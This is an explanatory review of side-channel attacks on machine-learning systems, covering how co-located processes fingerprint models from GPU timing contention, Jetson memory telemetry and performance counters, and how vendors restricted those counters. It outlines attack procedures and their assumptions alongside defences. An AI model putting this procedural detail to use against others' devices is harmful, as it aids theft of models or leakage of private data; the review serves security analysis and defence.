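# What side-channel attacks on machine-learning systems assume about co-located processes and device telemetry

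## What an attacker needs in order to identify a model from its resource use

A side channel is information about a computation that leaks through its physical or timing effects rather than its intended output. Researchers have long studied such leaks in cryptographic hardware, where the secret is a short key. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys the newer work on neural networks. These machine-learning models pass their input through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic with its own learned numbers, called weights. A running network occupies memory, keeps processors busy, draws power and slows down whatever else uses the same chip, and people who cannot see the model can sometimes observe some of these effects.

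The least ambitious use of such a leak is model fingerprinting, which identifies the known model or family of models that is running without recovering its weights. Model extraction recovers the layer structure, settings or weights. A typical fingerprinting attack relies on a co-located process, a program the attacker runs on the same physical machine or chip as the victim's program. This process can be unprivileged, with only an ordinary user's rights. Published attacks of this kind often report scores above 90%, but the researchers put both programs on one machine, chose the candidate models and usually limited other activity on it. An attacker who doesn't control the machine has to get these conditions some other way.

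### Why a network leaves a trace

The layers of a network run in a fixed order, and each layer's design determines how much memory and arithmetic it needs, so different architectures (arrangements of layers) use different amounts in a different order. For example, a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, might have 64 filters that each cover a 3-by-3 patch across 64 input channels. Each filter then has 576 weights and the layer has 36,864, which take up about 147 kilobytes at four bytes each. If the layer's output is a grid of 56 by 56 positions, the device does about 116 million multiplications each time it runs the layer, regardless of what the image shows.

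Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues (2022), in *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*, exploit this regularity on small NVIDIA Jetson computers. They argue that because the order of layers is fixed, the pattern of memory use follows the architecture even when a run goes faster or slower. Variants of one design also resemble each other. They treat ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 as one family because the two share a backbone, although they have different numbers of layers.

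Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, trained 20 image models on a GPU (a graphics processing unit, the chip that does most neural-network arithmetic) while timing a small program of their own on the same chip. Single design choices in a model changed the recurring pattern in the program's timings. VGG-13, which has two more layers than VGG-11, produced a longer pattern, and adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales values between layers, lengthened it again. ShuffleNet variants with different numbers of filters produced patterns of similar length but different timings.

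None of this makes a trace unique. Motta (2026), in *TEXAS*, a master's thesis on GPU fingerprinting, reports F1 scores from 0.63 for structurally similar models up to 0.96 for distinct ones. (The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of true cases that the classifier finds.)

### The procedure, and what it takes for granted

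The attacks differ a good deal in their signals and very little in their outline:

1. The attacker obtains a replica, a copy of the victim's device and software.
2. On the replica the attacker runs each candidate model, records the signal, and labels every recording with the model's name.
3. The attacker trains a classifier on the labelled recordings.
4. The attacker's co-located process records the same signal while the victim's model runs.
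5. The classifier assigns the new recording to one of the candidates.

Patwari and colleagues rescale every trace to run from 0 to 1 to remove differences caused by the operating system's own memory use, which varies from case to case. The useful information is in the shape of the curve. Motta classifies in stages, first identifying the broad category, such as transformer or convolutional network, and then the family or the exact model.

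For the final answer to mean anything, the following have to hold:

- Shared device: the attacker's program runs on the same machine or chip as the victim's.
- Usable signal: the program can read or produce a measurement fine enough to separate the candidates.
- Matching hardware and software: what the attacker learned on the replica carries over to the victim.
- Little else running: the recording reflects the victim's model and not its neighbours.

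An attacker may need to match the victim's exact hardware model. Motta says that a classifier trained on one GPU model, an RTX 4070 in his example, does not transfer directly to another. Patwari and colleagues had to build a new classifier for each type of Jetson because run times and the number of active processor cores differ. Software can matter too. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache* (2018) describes an attack through the processor's cache, a small fast memory that programs share, and assumes that attacker and victim use the same shared deep-learning framework (the library that runs the network). Attackers with physical access may still need a match. In the threat model of *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023), attackers can physically access a microcontroller, but they still buy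 the same hardware on the market and know which framework it runs. An attacker can buy a copy of a mass-produced device, but has to find out how somebody else's server is configured before matching it.

Headline scores tend to obscure the assumption that the machine is running nothing besides the target model. Patwari and colleagues state that they assume one network runs at a time with no background processes, and they defend this on the ground that a small device usually has one job. Kim and colleagues tested their attack with and without other programs running on an RTX 4090. With nothing else running, it reached an F1 score of 95.75%. With one to three extra programs on the GPU, and the same number during profiling and attack, the average was 85.87%. When they profiled with one extra program and attacked with three, the score fell to 50.16%.

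Background activity on the machine makes the attack less accurate, especially when it differs from the activity the attacker prepared for. Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could check the level of background activity with ordinary user tools and adapt. This seems plausible, but they did not test it, and it would require readable device statistics, which their attack otherwise does not need.

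### Reading telemetry and timing contention

One of two sources of a usable signal is telemetry, the readings that a device reports about itself, such as memory in use, load, clock speed, temperature and power. Performance counters are closely related. They are hardware registers that count low-level events, such as memory reads, to help developers tune programs. Reading telemetry hardly disturbs the machine, but a reading for the whole device combines the activity of everything on it, which is why Patwari and colleagues need little else running on the device.

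The other source is contention, the slowdown of one program when another uses the same hardware. The attacker runs a small job repeatedly and times each run. The job takes longer when the victim is using the same part of the chip, and the sequence of delays is the trace. Motta uses two such jobs, one after the other, to load two different parts of the GPU. Both require only the ability to launch work and read a clock, which every user of CUDA (NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs) has.

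A single component can leak information through both contention and performance counters. *NVBleed* (2025), a study of the NVLink connection between NVIDIA GPUs, finds that contention changes timing and, separately, that accessible performance counters reveal communication patterns.

The distinction matters for defence. An operator can put a reading behind administrator rights. No permission of that sort stops a program from noticing that its own work is late. Coarser clocks would help, and Kim and colleagues consider restricting the timing functions that they used, but they warn that other timing methods may get round it. (They also describe their attack as free of contention, because they reserve the word for rivalry over a specific resource such as a cache. What they time is still one program's delay while another has the chip.)

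Some demonstrations are covert channels, in which two cooperating programs deliberately use a leak to pass data. *NVBleed* includes one that carries over 70 kilobits per second with an error rate of 4.78%. This is good evidence that a signal exists but weak evidence about what an attacker could learn from a victim, because the sending program is designed to produce a clear signal and a victim's program is not. *NVBleed* therefore tests application fingerprinting separately.

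### Ways of sharing a GPU

An attacker who wants to measure contention by timing has to run a workload on the victim's chip, and what the attacker can learn from it depends on how the chip is shared.

- Whole device. One user has the entire GPU, and no stranger's program runs on it. The attacker is left with the rest of the machine, or with connections between GPUs, where *NVBleed* reports leakage even between virtual machines (the simulated computers that cloud providers rent out).
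- Time slicing. Programs take turns, and during its turn a program has the whole GPU. This is NVIDIA's default. Kim and colleagues measured the longest turn at about 2 milliseconds. Turns can be shorter, depending on the work a program has submitted, and their attack depends on that variation.
- MPS, NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. Several CUDA programs run on one GPU at the same moment. They stop waiting for each other's turns and compete for caches and memory pipelines instead. Graphics programs cannot join, so they still alternate with the CUDA programs.
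- MIG, NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU. The hardware divides one GPU into instances with their own compute units and memory. Server-grade chips have offered it since the Ampere generation. Kim and colleagues recommend it against their own attack, provided that nobody lets the attacker into the victim's instance. *Behind Bars* (2026) nevertheless reports that some memory operations in one instance affect timing in another.
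- Virtual GPU. Each virtual machine sees what looks like a GPU of its own, while the physical chip serves the machines in turns of some milliseconds. Jin, Guo and Zhang present what they believe are the first side-channel attacks on virtualised GPUs in a cloud setting. Their targets were a computer game and web browsing, not a machine-learning model.

How often cloud customers meet each of these arrangements is a separate matter from how each one leaks.

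### What a reported accuracy measures

The chance that one attempt succeeds is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(success) = P(co-location) × P(usable signal | co-location) × P(correct answer | co-location and usable signal)

The vertical bar means "given". A reported accuracy estimates the last factor and says nothing about the other two.

The chance of co-location can matter more than the classifier's accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker lands on the victim's machine in 10% of attempts, finds a usable signal there half the time, and identifies the right model from that signal 95% of the time. The attack then succeeds in 4.75% of attempts. Raising the classifier's accuracy to 99% would increase that to 4.95%, while doubling the chance of co-location would increase it to 9.5%.

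The product describes a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of co-location, twenty attempts give about an 88% chance of at least one co-location. Repeated attempts do much less to improve the chance of getting a usable signal. If a provider has blocked access to a counter on all its machines, trying more of them won't make that counter readable.

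Laboratory accuracy usually overestimates even the last factor, because it holds only when the replica matches the target, the background activity is the same as in rehearsal, and the victim's model is on the attacker's list.

### Closed and open worlds

In a closed-world test, the attacker knows that the victim's model comes from a fixed list, whereas an open-world test allows any model. Patwari and colleagues work in a closed world and leave the open one to future research. Kim and colleagues likewise use a classifier whose probabilities sum to one across 20 candidate models. Such a classifier will label any other model as one of the 20 unless the attacker adds a rule for rejecting low-confidence answers.

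The tools for analyzing model identification come from website fingerprinting, where an observer guesses which page someone is visiting from the pattern of encrypted traffic. *RegulaTor* (2020) warns that an attacker may be able to monitor only a small part of the pages a user could visit, so false positives can easily outnumber true positives.

Suppose 1 device in 100 runs a model on the attacker's list, and a classifier correctly flags 99% of those devices but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 10,000 devices, it flags 99 of the 100 that run a listed model and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. About 17% of the flagged devices (99 of 594) run a listed model.

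*Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018) builds the base rate into the score. Let r be the number of unlisted cases for each listed one. Then

precision at r = TPR / (TPR + WPR + r × FPR)

where TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. WPR is the rate of wrong positives, cases in which the classifier notices a listed item but gives it another listed item's name. In the example r is 99 and WPR is zero, so the formula gives 0.99 / (0.99 + 99 × 0.05), again about 17%. The table keeps the true-positive rate at 99% and varies the rest.

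| Devices running a listed model | Precision at 5% false positives | Precision at 0.5% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 11 | 66% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 17% |

*Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) holds false positives to 0.5% in many of its comparisons and mainly uses r = 10, the table's top row. It also stresses that a low false-positive rate is not enough, because a classifier can achieve one by rarely giving a positive answer.

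An attacker who targets one particular product may already have reason to think that it runs one of a few popular models. Patwari and colleagues argue that developers tend to reuse well-known networks from public repositories. Where that is true, the base rate is high and the closed-world figure is close to the relevant one. This argument is much weaker for a company that designs its own networks.

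### What the answer is worth

Mohammadi and colleagues treat trained models as intellectual property and distinguish three things an attacker might take: the architecture, the parameters (the weights and similar learned numbers) and the input data. They rate knowledge of the architecture as strongly relevant to copying a model and to evasion (altering inputs so that the model gives wrong answers), but of limited use for finding out whether a given record was in the training data. They rate knowledge of the parameters as strongly relevant to all three attacks.

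Within the architecture category, a fingerprint reveals relatively little. An attacker who identifies a model as a ResNet learns only which public design the company chose, which seems a fairly minor trade secret. The stronger reason for concern is that knowing the design helps the attacker target a later attack.

Patwari and colleagues measured how much knowing a model's family helps an attacker fool it. Their victim was DenseNet-121, which classified about 83% of ordinary test images correctly. They altered images to fool substitute models and then gave the altered images to the victim. Its accuracy fell to between 51% and 61% when the substitutes came from the wrong family, and to 28% when the substitutes were three DenseNets. The difference is large, but it was measured on only one victim, and one of the three DenseNets had exactly the victim's architecture. An attacker with many attempts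 could also skip the fingerprint and try substitutes from each popular family in turn.

The literature often fails to distinguish identifying a model from extracting it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists side-channel attacks as a class of model extraction. *InferNet* (2023) reports "100% model extraction accuracy" for a method that identifies an architecture from coarse GPU profiles, and Kim and colleagues call a choice among 20 candidates "model recovery", but both methods are fingerprinting. Motta is clearer that his attack does not try to obtain parameters or training data, although it does try to estimate features such as the number of convolutional layers.

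Recovering a model's weights takes much more work than identifying the model. Mohammadi and colleagues describe BarraCUDA, an attack that recovers weights from the electromagnetic emissions of a Jetson Nano. The attacker already knows the architecture, can choose the inputs, places a probe next to the GPU, and records about 15 million traces over ten days.

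## An edge device whose system statistics any user can read

Patwari and colleagues needed only an ordinary user account, whereas BarraCUDA required a probe beside the chip and ten days of recording. They read tegrastats, a utility that NVIDIA supplies with its Jetson boards so that developers can see how much memory and processor time their programs use. Even without administrator rights, it reported the total memory in use, the load on each core of the main processor (the CPU) and the load on the GPU. From these readings they worked out which family of image-recognition network the board was running.

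The paper assumes the attacker has already gained access to the device through a remote login or a malicious app, and it doesn't estimate how often this would happen. It also assumes that the type of board is known, that a single network runs with nothing in the background, and that the network belongs to one of a fixed list of families. The attacker doesn't need physical access, knowledge of the weights or a way to send inputs to the network.

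### Why total memory gives so much away

The CPU and GPU on a Jetson share one memory. When a program loads an image and a network's weights and hands both to the GPU, all the memory used shows up in a single total, which developers use to check whether the board is running out of memory. On a desktop or a server, the GPU usually has its own memory, so a reading of main memory misses most of what a neural network does on the GPU.

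Patwari and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark which found that a network's total memory use rises linearly with the size of its parameters, and they argue that a model's complexity can also be inferred from its memory use. But the rescaling they apply for their classifier discards the amount of memory and keeps only the pattern in which it rises and falls, so two networks of very different sizes could look alike if their curves had the same shape.

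Which part of a program's run the curve covers also matters. Each test program loaded an image, loaded a network with its weights, classified the image and exited, and the classifier used the middle eight seconds of the recording. Classifying one image is quick even on a small board, so much of those eight seconds was probably spent loading. None of the test programs ran like a security camera that loads its network at start-up and then classifies frames for months. Such a camera would keep the weights in memory throughout, so its curve would probably be much flatter, and an attacker who arrived after start-up might have to wait for a restart.

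### Known networks and unseen relatives

The main experiment used a Jetson Nano with 4 GB of memory. Patwari and colleagues recorded 3,200 traces, 400 for each of eight families: AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, SqueezeNet, ShuffleNet, MobileNet and Inception. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on four-fifths of the traces and tested it on the rest. It did badly on recordings shorter than three seconds, and at the shortest length it mistook most ResNets for DenseNets. Accuracy levelled off at 99% with recordings of seven or eight seconds.

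That figure is for networks that the classifier was trained on. Developers often change the number of layers in a public design, so a second test used variants of the training networks. For example, the classifier was trained on VGG-11 and VGG-19, then tested on VGG-13 and VGG-16. Its accuracy on 500 traces from these variants was 87.2%. AlexNet, MobileNet and Inception had no suitable variants, so this lower figure covers only five of the eight families.

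They then retrained the classifier with some of the readings left out. On known networks, memory alone gave 98.3%, GPU load alone 94.2% and CPU load alone 89.2%. On unseen relatives, memory with CPU load did best at 89.8%, slightly better than using all the readings, and GPU load alone did worst. They explain that a program needs much the same memory on every run, while processor load varies with scheduling and other factors. The loads still help when two families have similar memory curves. With memory alone, the classifier mostly labelled the unseen DenseNets as AlexNet or Inception.

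On the Nano, then, hiding GPU load would achieve little as long as total memory remained readable.

### A second program on the board

Patwari and colleagues tested how a co-located process affects the attack by running a second program that repeatedly encrypted and decrypted a block of data with AES, a standard cipher. They used the classifier they had trained without this program running. Its accuracy on known networks was 86.4% with a 10 MB block, 42.6% with 50 MB and 16.9% with 100 MB. Random guessing among the eight families would give 12.5%.

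They reply that a program that uses so much memory would also slow the victim's network considerably, so nobody is likely to run the two together on a small board. They include the 100 MB case for completeness. This is a fair point about the particular program they chose, but they give no figures for the slowdown, and many ordinary programs use 100 MB, which is only about 2.5% of the Nano's memory.

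The damage probably comes from variation in the encryption program's memory use. The program keeps taking and releasing memory, and when the recording is rescaled, a large swing from another program squeezes the network's own pattern into a smaller part of the range. A program that took 100 MB at the start and kept it would shift the whole curve by a constant, which rescaling removes. If this is right, the attacker's assumption of an otherwise idle device is stricter than necessary, because programs with steady memory use don't interfere. But the assumption is also fragile, because a fairly small program with irregular memory use is enough to spoil the recording.

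They also suggest that an attacker who knows what clean traces look like could recognise and discard disturbed ones. That would work on a device that runs maintenance tasks only occasionally. A device that always runs a second job may never produce a clean trace, so the attacker would have to train on noisy recordings, which they leave to future work. When the network is also an unseen relative of those used in training, even the mildest disturbance (10 MB) reduces accuracy, which was 69.6% in that case.

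### What "portability" required

Patwari and colleagues call the attack portable because it also succeeded on two other boards, the Jetson Xavier NX and the Jetson TX2. They repeated the whole procedure for each board, with new traces, a new recording length and a new classifier. They have therefore shown that all three boards leak in a similar way, but have not shown that an attacker can prepare on one board and attack another.

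An attacker who uses CPU load might need to know the victim's power mode as well as its board model. The Xavier NX has three power modes, which switch on different numbers of CPU cores, and the researchers recorded only in the default mode to avoid testing the others.

The test on a second software framework is harder to interpret. The main experiment used PyTorch, and the researchers repeated it with TensorFlow, another library for running networks. They report 99.1% for a classifier trained on "Train/Test set 1", a name they use for both the original PyTorch data and the new TensorFlow data. They almost certainly retrained the classifier on TensorFlow data, because they introduce the experiment as a replication and have just listed the TensorFlow networks in that set. If so, the test shows that TensorFlow programs differ from one another, but not whether a classifier trained on PyTorch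 would recognise them. The test was also easier, with four families, partly because the VGGs and the larger ResNets ran out of memory. The 94.0% for unseen relatives is doubtful as well, because DenseNet-201 appears in both the training list and the list of unseen networks.

They did keep the original classifier for a test of transfer learning, in which people commonly take a public network and retrain its last layers for a new task. They gave each network a new last layer with ten output classes instead of a thousand, and fed it smaller images. The classifier's accuracy was 71.7% on known networks and 82.4% on related networks it had not seen. Accuracy was lower on the known networks because only they included AlexNet, which the classifier got wrong every time.

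The table gives the results with all three readings in use.

| Test | New classifier? | Known networks | Unseen relatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jetson Nano, nothing else running | Trained for this test | 99% | 87.2% |
| Jetson Xavier NX | Yes | 98.5% | 79.8% |
| Jetson TX2 | Yes | 98.9% | 95.6% |
| TensorFlow on the Nano | Almost certainly | 99.1% | 94.0% |
| Networks adapted by transfer learning | No | 71.7% | 82.4% |
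| Encryption program, 10 MB | No | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| Encryption program, 50 MB | No | 42.6% | 38.6% |
| Encryption program, 100 MB | No | 16.9% | 21.4% |

On known networks, the classifier's accuracy was at least 98.5% when its training conditions matched the test conditions, and at most 86.4% when they didn't. The attack's accuracy therefore depends on how closely the attacker can reproduce the target's conditions during training, and an attacker with only an ordinary account may not be able to find out what all of those conditions are.

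### What else the foothold gives

Patwari and colleagues claim that knowing the victim model's family doubles the effect of an attack with altered images. In their test, the DenseNet victim's accuracy dropped 1.7 to 2.4 times as much, depending on which wrong family the attacker would otherwise have picked. But they gave the altered images directly to the victim, which an attacker who can only read system statistics can't do. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on phone AI, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) regard control over the inputs as a strong assumption because the user normally decides what the model receives.

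An attacker who can run code on the device may not need a side channel, because they may be able to copy the model file. Patwari and colleagues compare their method with other side channels, which often require physical access or active probing of a cache, but not with opening the file. On a Linux board such as a Jetson, any user can copy a model file that its owner has left readable to everyone. The copy contains the exact architecture and the weights, so the attacker needs no replica or classifier to get them. If the owner has restricted the file to the account that runs the network, an ordinary user can't open it, and the side channel can reveal information they couldn't get by copying.

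Phones keep each app's private files away from other apps, but anyone can install the same app on their own phone. Huang and colleagues describe tools that unpack an app and search it for files with recognisable extensions, such as .tflite, which marks models for one of Google's frameworks. They consider attacks on the stored model often more practical than attacks through its inputs, because the developer ships the model to every user. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a study of how to reconstruct models from compiled programs, cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that 41% of machine-learning apps didn't protect their models, and that models could be extracted from 66% of those that did.

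An attacker with a copy of the app can also use it for the same purpose as a fingerprint. Huang and colleagues describe work that compared models from Android apps with public ones, found the closest match and used it to build misleading inputs. In one such attack, Smart App Attack, the attacker inspected an app's model to identify the public model it was derived from. The attack succeeded against 38 of 53 apps that used transfer learning.

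Encryption makes this harder but not impossible. The app has to decrypt its model to run it, and several tools copy the model from memory at that moment. An attacker can do this on a phone they control. Huang and colleagues point out that assuming an attacker can do it on someone else's phone while the app runs is a much stronger assumption, and that custom encryption and unusual frameworks often make it difficult to recover a usable model at all. A developer can go further and run the network inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the hardware isolates from the ordinary operating system. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reviews several systems that do this with TrustZone, the version built into ARM chips.

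A fingerprint could help an attacker recover private weights in one case, when only part of the model is isolated. Some designs keep a few secrets inside the protected area and send disguised weights to the ordinary processor for speed. ArrowMatch, another attack in the review, recovers the private weights of such language models by comparing the disguised weights with the public model the developer started from. An attacker who doesn't know the public model would first have to identify it.

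Otherwise the fingerprint is useful mainly when the attacker has an ordinary account on the device but can't read the model file, and can't buy or download another copy of the product with the same model in it. That might be true of a board that runs a model made for one factory, but it wouldn't be true of most consumer products.

### Timing the memory instead of reading a statistic

The CPU and GPU share memory, which makes the tegrastats total informative but also causes contention. All traffic passes through one memory controller, so a program copying data on the CPU slows down when a network on the GPU is using the memory. Cieslewicz (2022) built an attack that uses this delay, for the kind of chip found in phones and small computers, in his master's thesis *Extracting Neural Network Models via Contention-Based Side Channel Attacks*. He assumes that the victim has installed the attacker's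 app from an app store. The app runs only on the CPU and has no access to the GPU, performance counters or system statistics. It repeatedly copies a block of memory and times each copy.

The attacker tries to learn more than which family the network belongs to. His classifier, adapted from a speech-recognition system that turned sound into letters, turns the sequence of delays into a sequence of layers. This is a limited form of model extraction, because it recovers the order of the layers but not their sizes or weights. He trained the classifier on about 360 randomly generated networks, so the victim's exact network need not be among them. It must, however, consist of the types of step the classifier knows: convolution, pooling (which shrinks the data between layers), loading and saving.

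The score is the layer error rate, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted sequence into the true one, divided by the true sequence's length. On 20 further generated networks the rate was 2.5%. It was higher on well-known networks: 8.0% for VGG-19, 10.0% for ResNet-34, 13.6% for VGG-16 and 17.0% for ResNet-18. The thesis gives an average of 5% in its abstract, but these four average about 12%. Short layers are the main difficulty. One timed copy takes 0.7 milliseconds and an average pooling layer in VGG-19 lasts under 0.3, so a pooling layer can start and finish within a single measurement. The method also can't detect branches. A ResNet sends data around some of its layers by a shortcut, but the attack recovers only the order in which the chip ran the layers.

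Cieslewicz ran no test on a phone. His device was a Jetson Xavier AGX, and several features of the set-up helped him in ways that an app-store program couldn't count on:

- He ran the timing program on two CPU cores that he had isolated from all other work. Reserving cores like this is normally a job for an administrator.
- He modified the program that ran the victim's network so that it signalled when it was at work. A real attacker would have to find the start of each run in the trace, which may be feasible because repeated runs produce a visibly repeating pattern.
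- He combined 150 recordings of each network. The error rate was noticeably higher with fewer than ten, though it improved little beyond about 25.

To test the effect of noise, he added random variation to the recorded traces, and the error rate rose to 10.8% at the highest level. This is a weaker test than running the encryption program on the Jetson Nano, because a real co-located process uses memory in bursts that could look like layers, not in random variation of a steady size.

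Later work suggests that the signal persists on newer hardware. *MC3* (Dagli, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a covert channel on three boards of the later Jetson Orin generation. The sending program copies memory to signal a 1 and sleeps to signal a 0, and the receiving program detects the change in its own speed. Neither program has special privileges. The paper reports speeds of up to 6.4 kilobits per second, with an error rate below 1% in one place and an accuracy of 95% in another. At 1.3 kilobits per second, it reports 99.99% accuracy. These results support the assumption that an ordinary program can detect memory contention on an Orin board. Because the sender cooperates, they leave open whether such a program could recognise a network there.

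As a defence, Cieslewicz suggests that the memory controller could give the victim's requests priority or add random delays to the attacker's. He also considers covering the signal with artificial traffic, but enough traffic to hide it would probably slow the whole device.

### Newer boards, phones and local language models

The 2022 accuracy figures were measured on three boards that NVIDIA has since replaced with faster ones, and the attack's design implies that each new board needs a new classifier. The tool is still available. NVIDIA's documentation page, *Tegrastats Utility*, lists total memory in use among the readings, and RidgeRun's *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor*, a developer guide to a recent and much larger board, says the program is already installed. RidgeRun tells readers to start it with administrator privileges, which may be a requirement on that board or only a habit.

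Reserving tegrastats for administrators, as Patwari and colleagues propose, may matter less than it seems, because Linux itself normally reports total memory use and CPU load to every user. The attacker would lose the GPU reading but keep the other two, unless the maker of the product had closed those routes too. How much the attacker would lose depends on the board. For unseen relatives, memory with CPU load was the best combination on the Nano and reached 94.0% on the TX2, but on the Xavier NX it reached only 77.4%, against 86.6% for memory with GPU load. Background activity has probably changed more than access to these statistics. A larger board has room for several programs at once, so the assumption of a single network on an otherwise idle device is harder to defend there than on a Nano.

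Newer boards also report power. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of the energy that vision-language models use, reads the power of a Jetson Orin NX from system files ten times a second. The built-in sensor of the larger AGX Orin has a similar time resolution, roughly 0.1 second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes a faster external meter. At that rate, eight seconds gives about 80 readings, compared with some 5,000 memory readings in the 2022 attack. Both papers measure power, but neither uses it to identify a model. Vendors have since restricted some other power readings and counters.

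On phones, reading system-wide statistics has a longer history as a way to identify apps. Patwari and colleagues based part of their idea on an iPhone attack that used overall memory and network activity. Huang and colleagues' taxonomy lists only two side-channel attacks for identifying models, alongside eight works that take the model from the app or from memory. One of the two attacks uses a power monitor and the other uses the processor's cache, so neither depends on statistics that every app on the phone can read.

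Much of the recent side-channel work on local language models targets the text they process rather than the models themselves. *I Know What You Said* (2025) and *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) use traces of the processor's cache. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) recovers output and information about prompts from the electromagnetic emissions of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, so the attacker must be close to the device. The change of target makes sense because the model in that last study is a small version of Llama that anyone can download, and its user's conversations are likely to be worth more to an attacker than the model's name.

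The 2022 method would need some redesign to identify a language model anyway. A model with a billion parameters takes up about 2 GB at two bytes per parameter, or 0.5 GB if the developer compresses each to half a byte. Memory use would therefore give an attacker an ambiguous hint about the model's size, but the method's rescaling removes that information.

Some phones also make the model's identity public. Android's AICore offers Google's Gemini Nano to many apps as a shared system service, which *Exploiting PendingIntent Provenance Confusion to Spoof Android SDK Authentication* (2026) describes as protected by allowlists and isolation. An attacker who knows that an app uses this service already knows the model's family. If the system's model is less well documented, the attacker can study a copy using their own phone. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), for example, begins by reverse-engineering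 the on-device model that an Android service uses to detect nudity in images.

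## Performance and power counters that vendors later restricted

Any user could read the memory total that Patwari and colleagues relied on in 2022, and probably still can on most Jetson boards. Any user could once read GPU performance counters too. In early 2019 NVIDIA gave administrators a way to restrict access to them, and soon afterwards it restricted access by default. Attack papers from before the change describe their attacker as an ordinary user, which was accurate then, but on a machine with a current driver an ordinary user who tries to read the counters gets an error message.

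### What a spy program could measure in 2018

Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018), in *Rendered Insecure*, present what they believe are the first general side-channel attacks on GPUs. They studied three signals that a program could obtain with an ordinary user's rights:

- Memory allocation. NVIDIA lets any program ask how much of the GPU's memory is free. A program that keeps asking can see when other programs take or release memory, and how much. The researchers could ask about 16,000 times a second.
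- Performance counters. NVIDIA's profiling tools gave the spy program counts of memory reads, cache misses, stalled instructions and similar events.
- Timing. The spy can time its own operations while the victim runs.

The attack on a neural network used performance counters. Memory allocation served mainly to spy on web browsing, where it identified with 90.4% accuracy which of 200 popular websites a user had opened.

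The victim was a small benchmark program that trains a network by back-propagation, the step that works out how to adjust each weight. The researchers varied the size of the network's input layer between 64 and 65,536 neurons (the units that make up a layer), and the spy had to infer it. *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019), the same group's journal version, explains that the GPU showed each program only the counters for its own work. The spy's counters still exposed the victim's activity, because when the victim's data pushed the spy's data out of a cache, the spy's next read missed the cache and its own counter recorded the miss.

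The spy ran a long series of short jobs next to the victim. Each job used parts of the cache and arithmetic units that the victim also needed, and the spy read its counters when the job finished. The researchers reduced each counter's sequence to a few statistics, such as its average, slope and skew, and trained a classifier on ten recordings for each layer size. The best classifier had a precision of 88.6% and an F1 score of 86.6%. Variation in writes to the GPU's memory was among the most useful features.

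The attack recovers only one number, the size of the network's input layer, chosen from sizes that the attacker has already recorded. It doesn't reveal the order of the layers or their weights. The input layer's size usually isn't much of a secret, because many image networks take pictures of a standard size. But the experiment does show that a program's own counters carry information about a neighbouring program, and later attacks used this to recover more.

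Naghibijouybari and colleagues considered fine-grained timing too noisy for spying on a GPU because thousands of threads are active at once. Since 2018, the counters have become harder to access, but timing has become more useful because researchers have built attacks that time contention at a coarser scale.

### A fix that administrators had to switch on

The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA, and the flaw received the number CVE-2018-6260 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. NVIDIA rated its severity 2.2 out of 10, which counts as low. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it at 5.5, or medium, in its database entry *CVE-2018-6260* (2018).

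Both numbers come from CVSS, a scoring system that, for a flaw of this kind, adds a figure for how easy the attack is to a figure for how much harm it does. NVIDIA assumed that the attack is complex, needs some action by another user and causes a low loss of confidentiality, which gives 0.76 + 1.41, rounded up to 2.2. If the attack is instead simple, needs no action by anyone else and causes a high loss of confidentiality, the score is 1.83 + 3.60, rounded up to 5.5. NVIDIA's low figure for harm seems fair for an attack that recovers the size of one layer, but it is harder to defend for the same paper's attacks on web browsing, which included timing keystrokes in a password box.

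NVIDIA restricted the counters in stages. NVIDIA's *Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD driver 410.93 [long-lived branch release]* introduced a setting that limits them to administrators. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2019), published that February, listed updated drivers for Windows and Linux, including 419.17 and 418.43, but added that "more action is required" after installing them. An administrator still had to turn the restriction on, so a machine with an updated driver could still have open counters. According to Softpedia, the restriction became the default with Linux driver 418.56.

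The restriction also left two of the three signals available. NVIDIA's documentation applies it to performance counters and hardware events, and a program can still check how much GPU memory is free or time its own work.

Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested a defence for the memory signal, using 50 websites. Even under a strict limit on how often a program could query memory, the attack still reached about 40% precision. Rounding the readings to the nearest 8 MB reduced precision to about 7%, and combining 4 MB rounding with a rate limit reduced it to almost 4%, compared with 2% for random guessing. They expected similar limits to work for the counters but didn't test them. They argued for coarser readings because developers would keep some use of them, whereas an access restriction takes the counters away from most users entirely, which has affected how well the restriction lasts.

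### Who can read the counters now

On Linux, NVIDIA's driver by default limits the counters to the root account and to users with a broad administrative permission, according to *Chapter 9. Known Issues* in the driver's documentation. Newer drivers also accept a narrower permission meant for performance monitoring. On Windows, only administrators can use the counters by default, as NVIDIA's *Manage GPU Performance Counters* states. Access is stricter on Jetson boards and other devices with NVIDIA's Tegra chips, where the owner has to enable profiling support in the system's hardware description and then run the profiler as root, although this doesn't affect tegrastats.

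A container has its own view of files and processes but shares the host machine's operating-system kernel. According to NVIDIA, profiling inside a container works only if someone has enabled access on the host or an administrator started the container with extra permissions. Root access inside an ordinary container is therefore not enough to lift the restriction. Customers who rent a virtual machine with a whole GPU can usually lift it, because they administer the machine the driver runs in, but no other customer shares that GPU for them to spy on.

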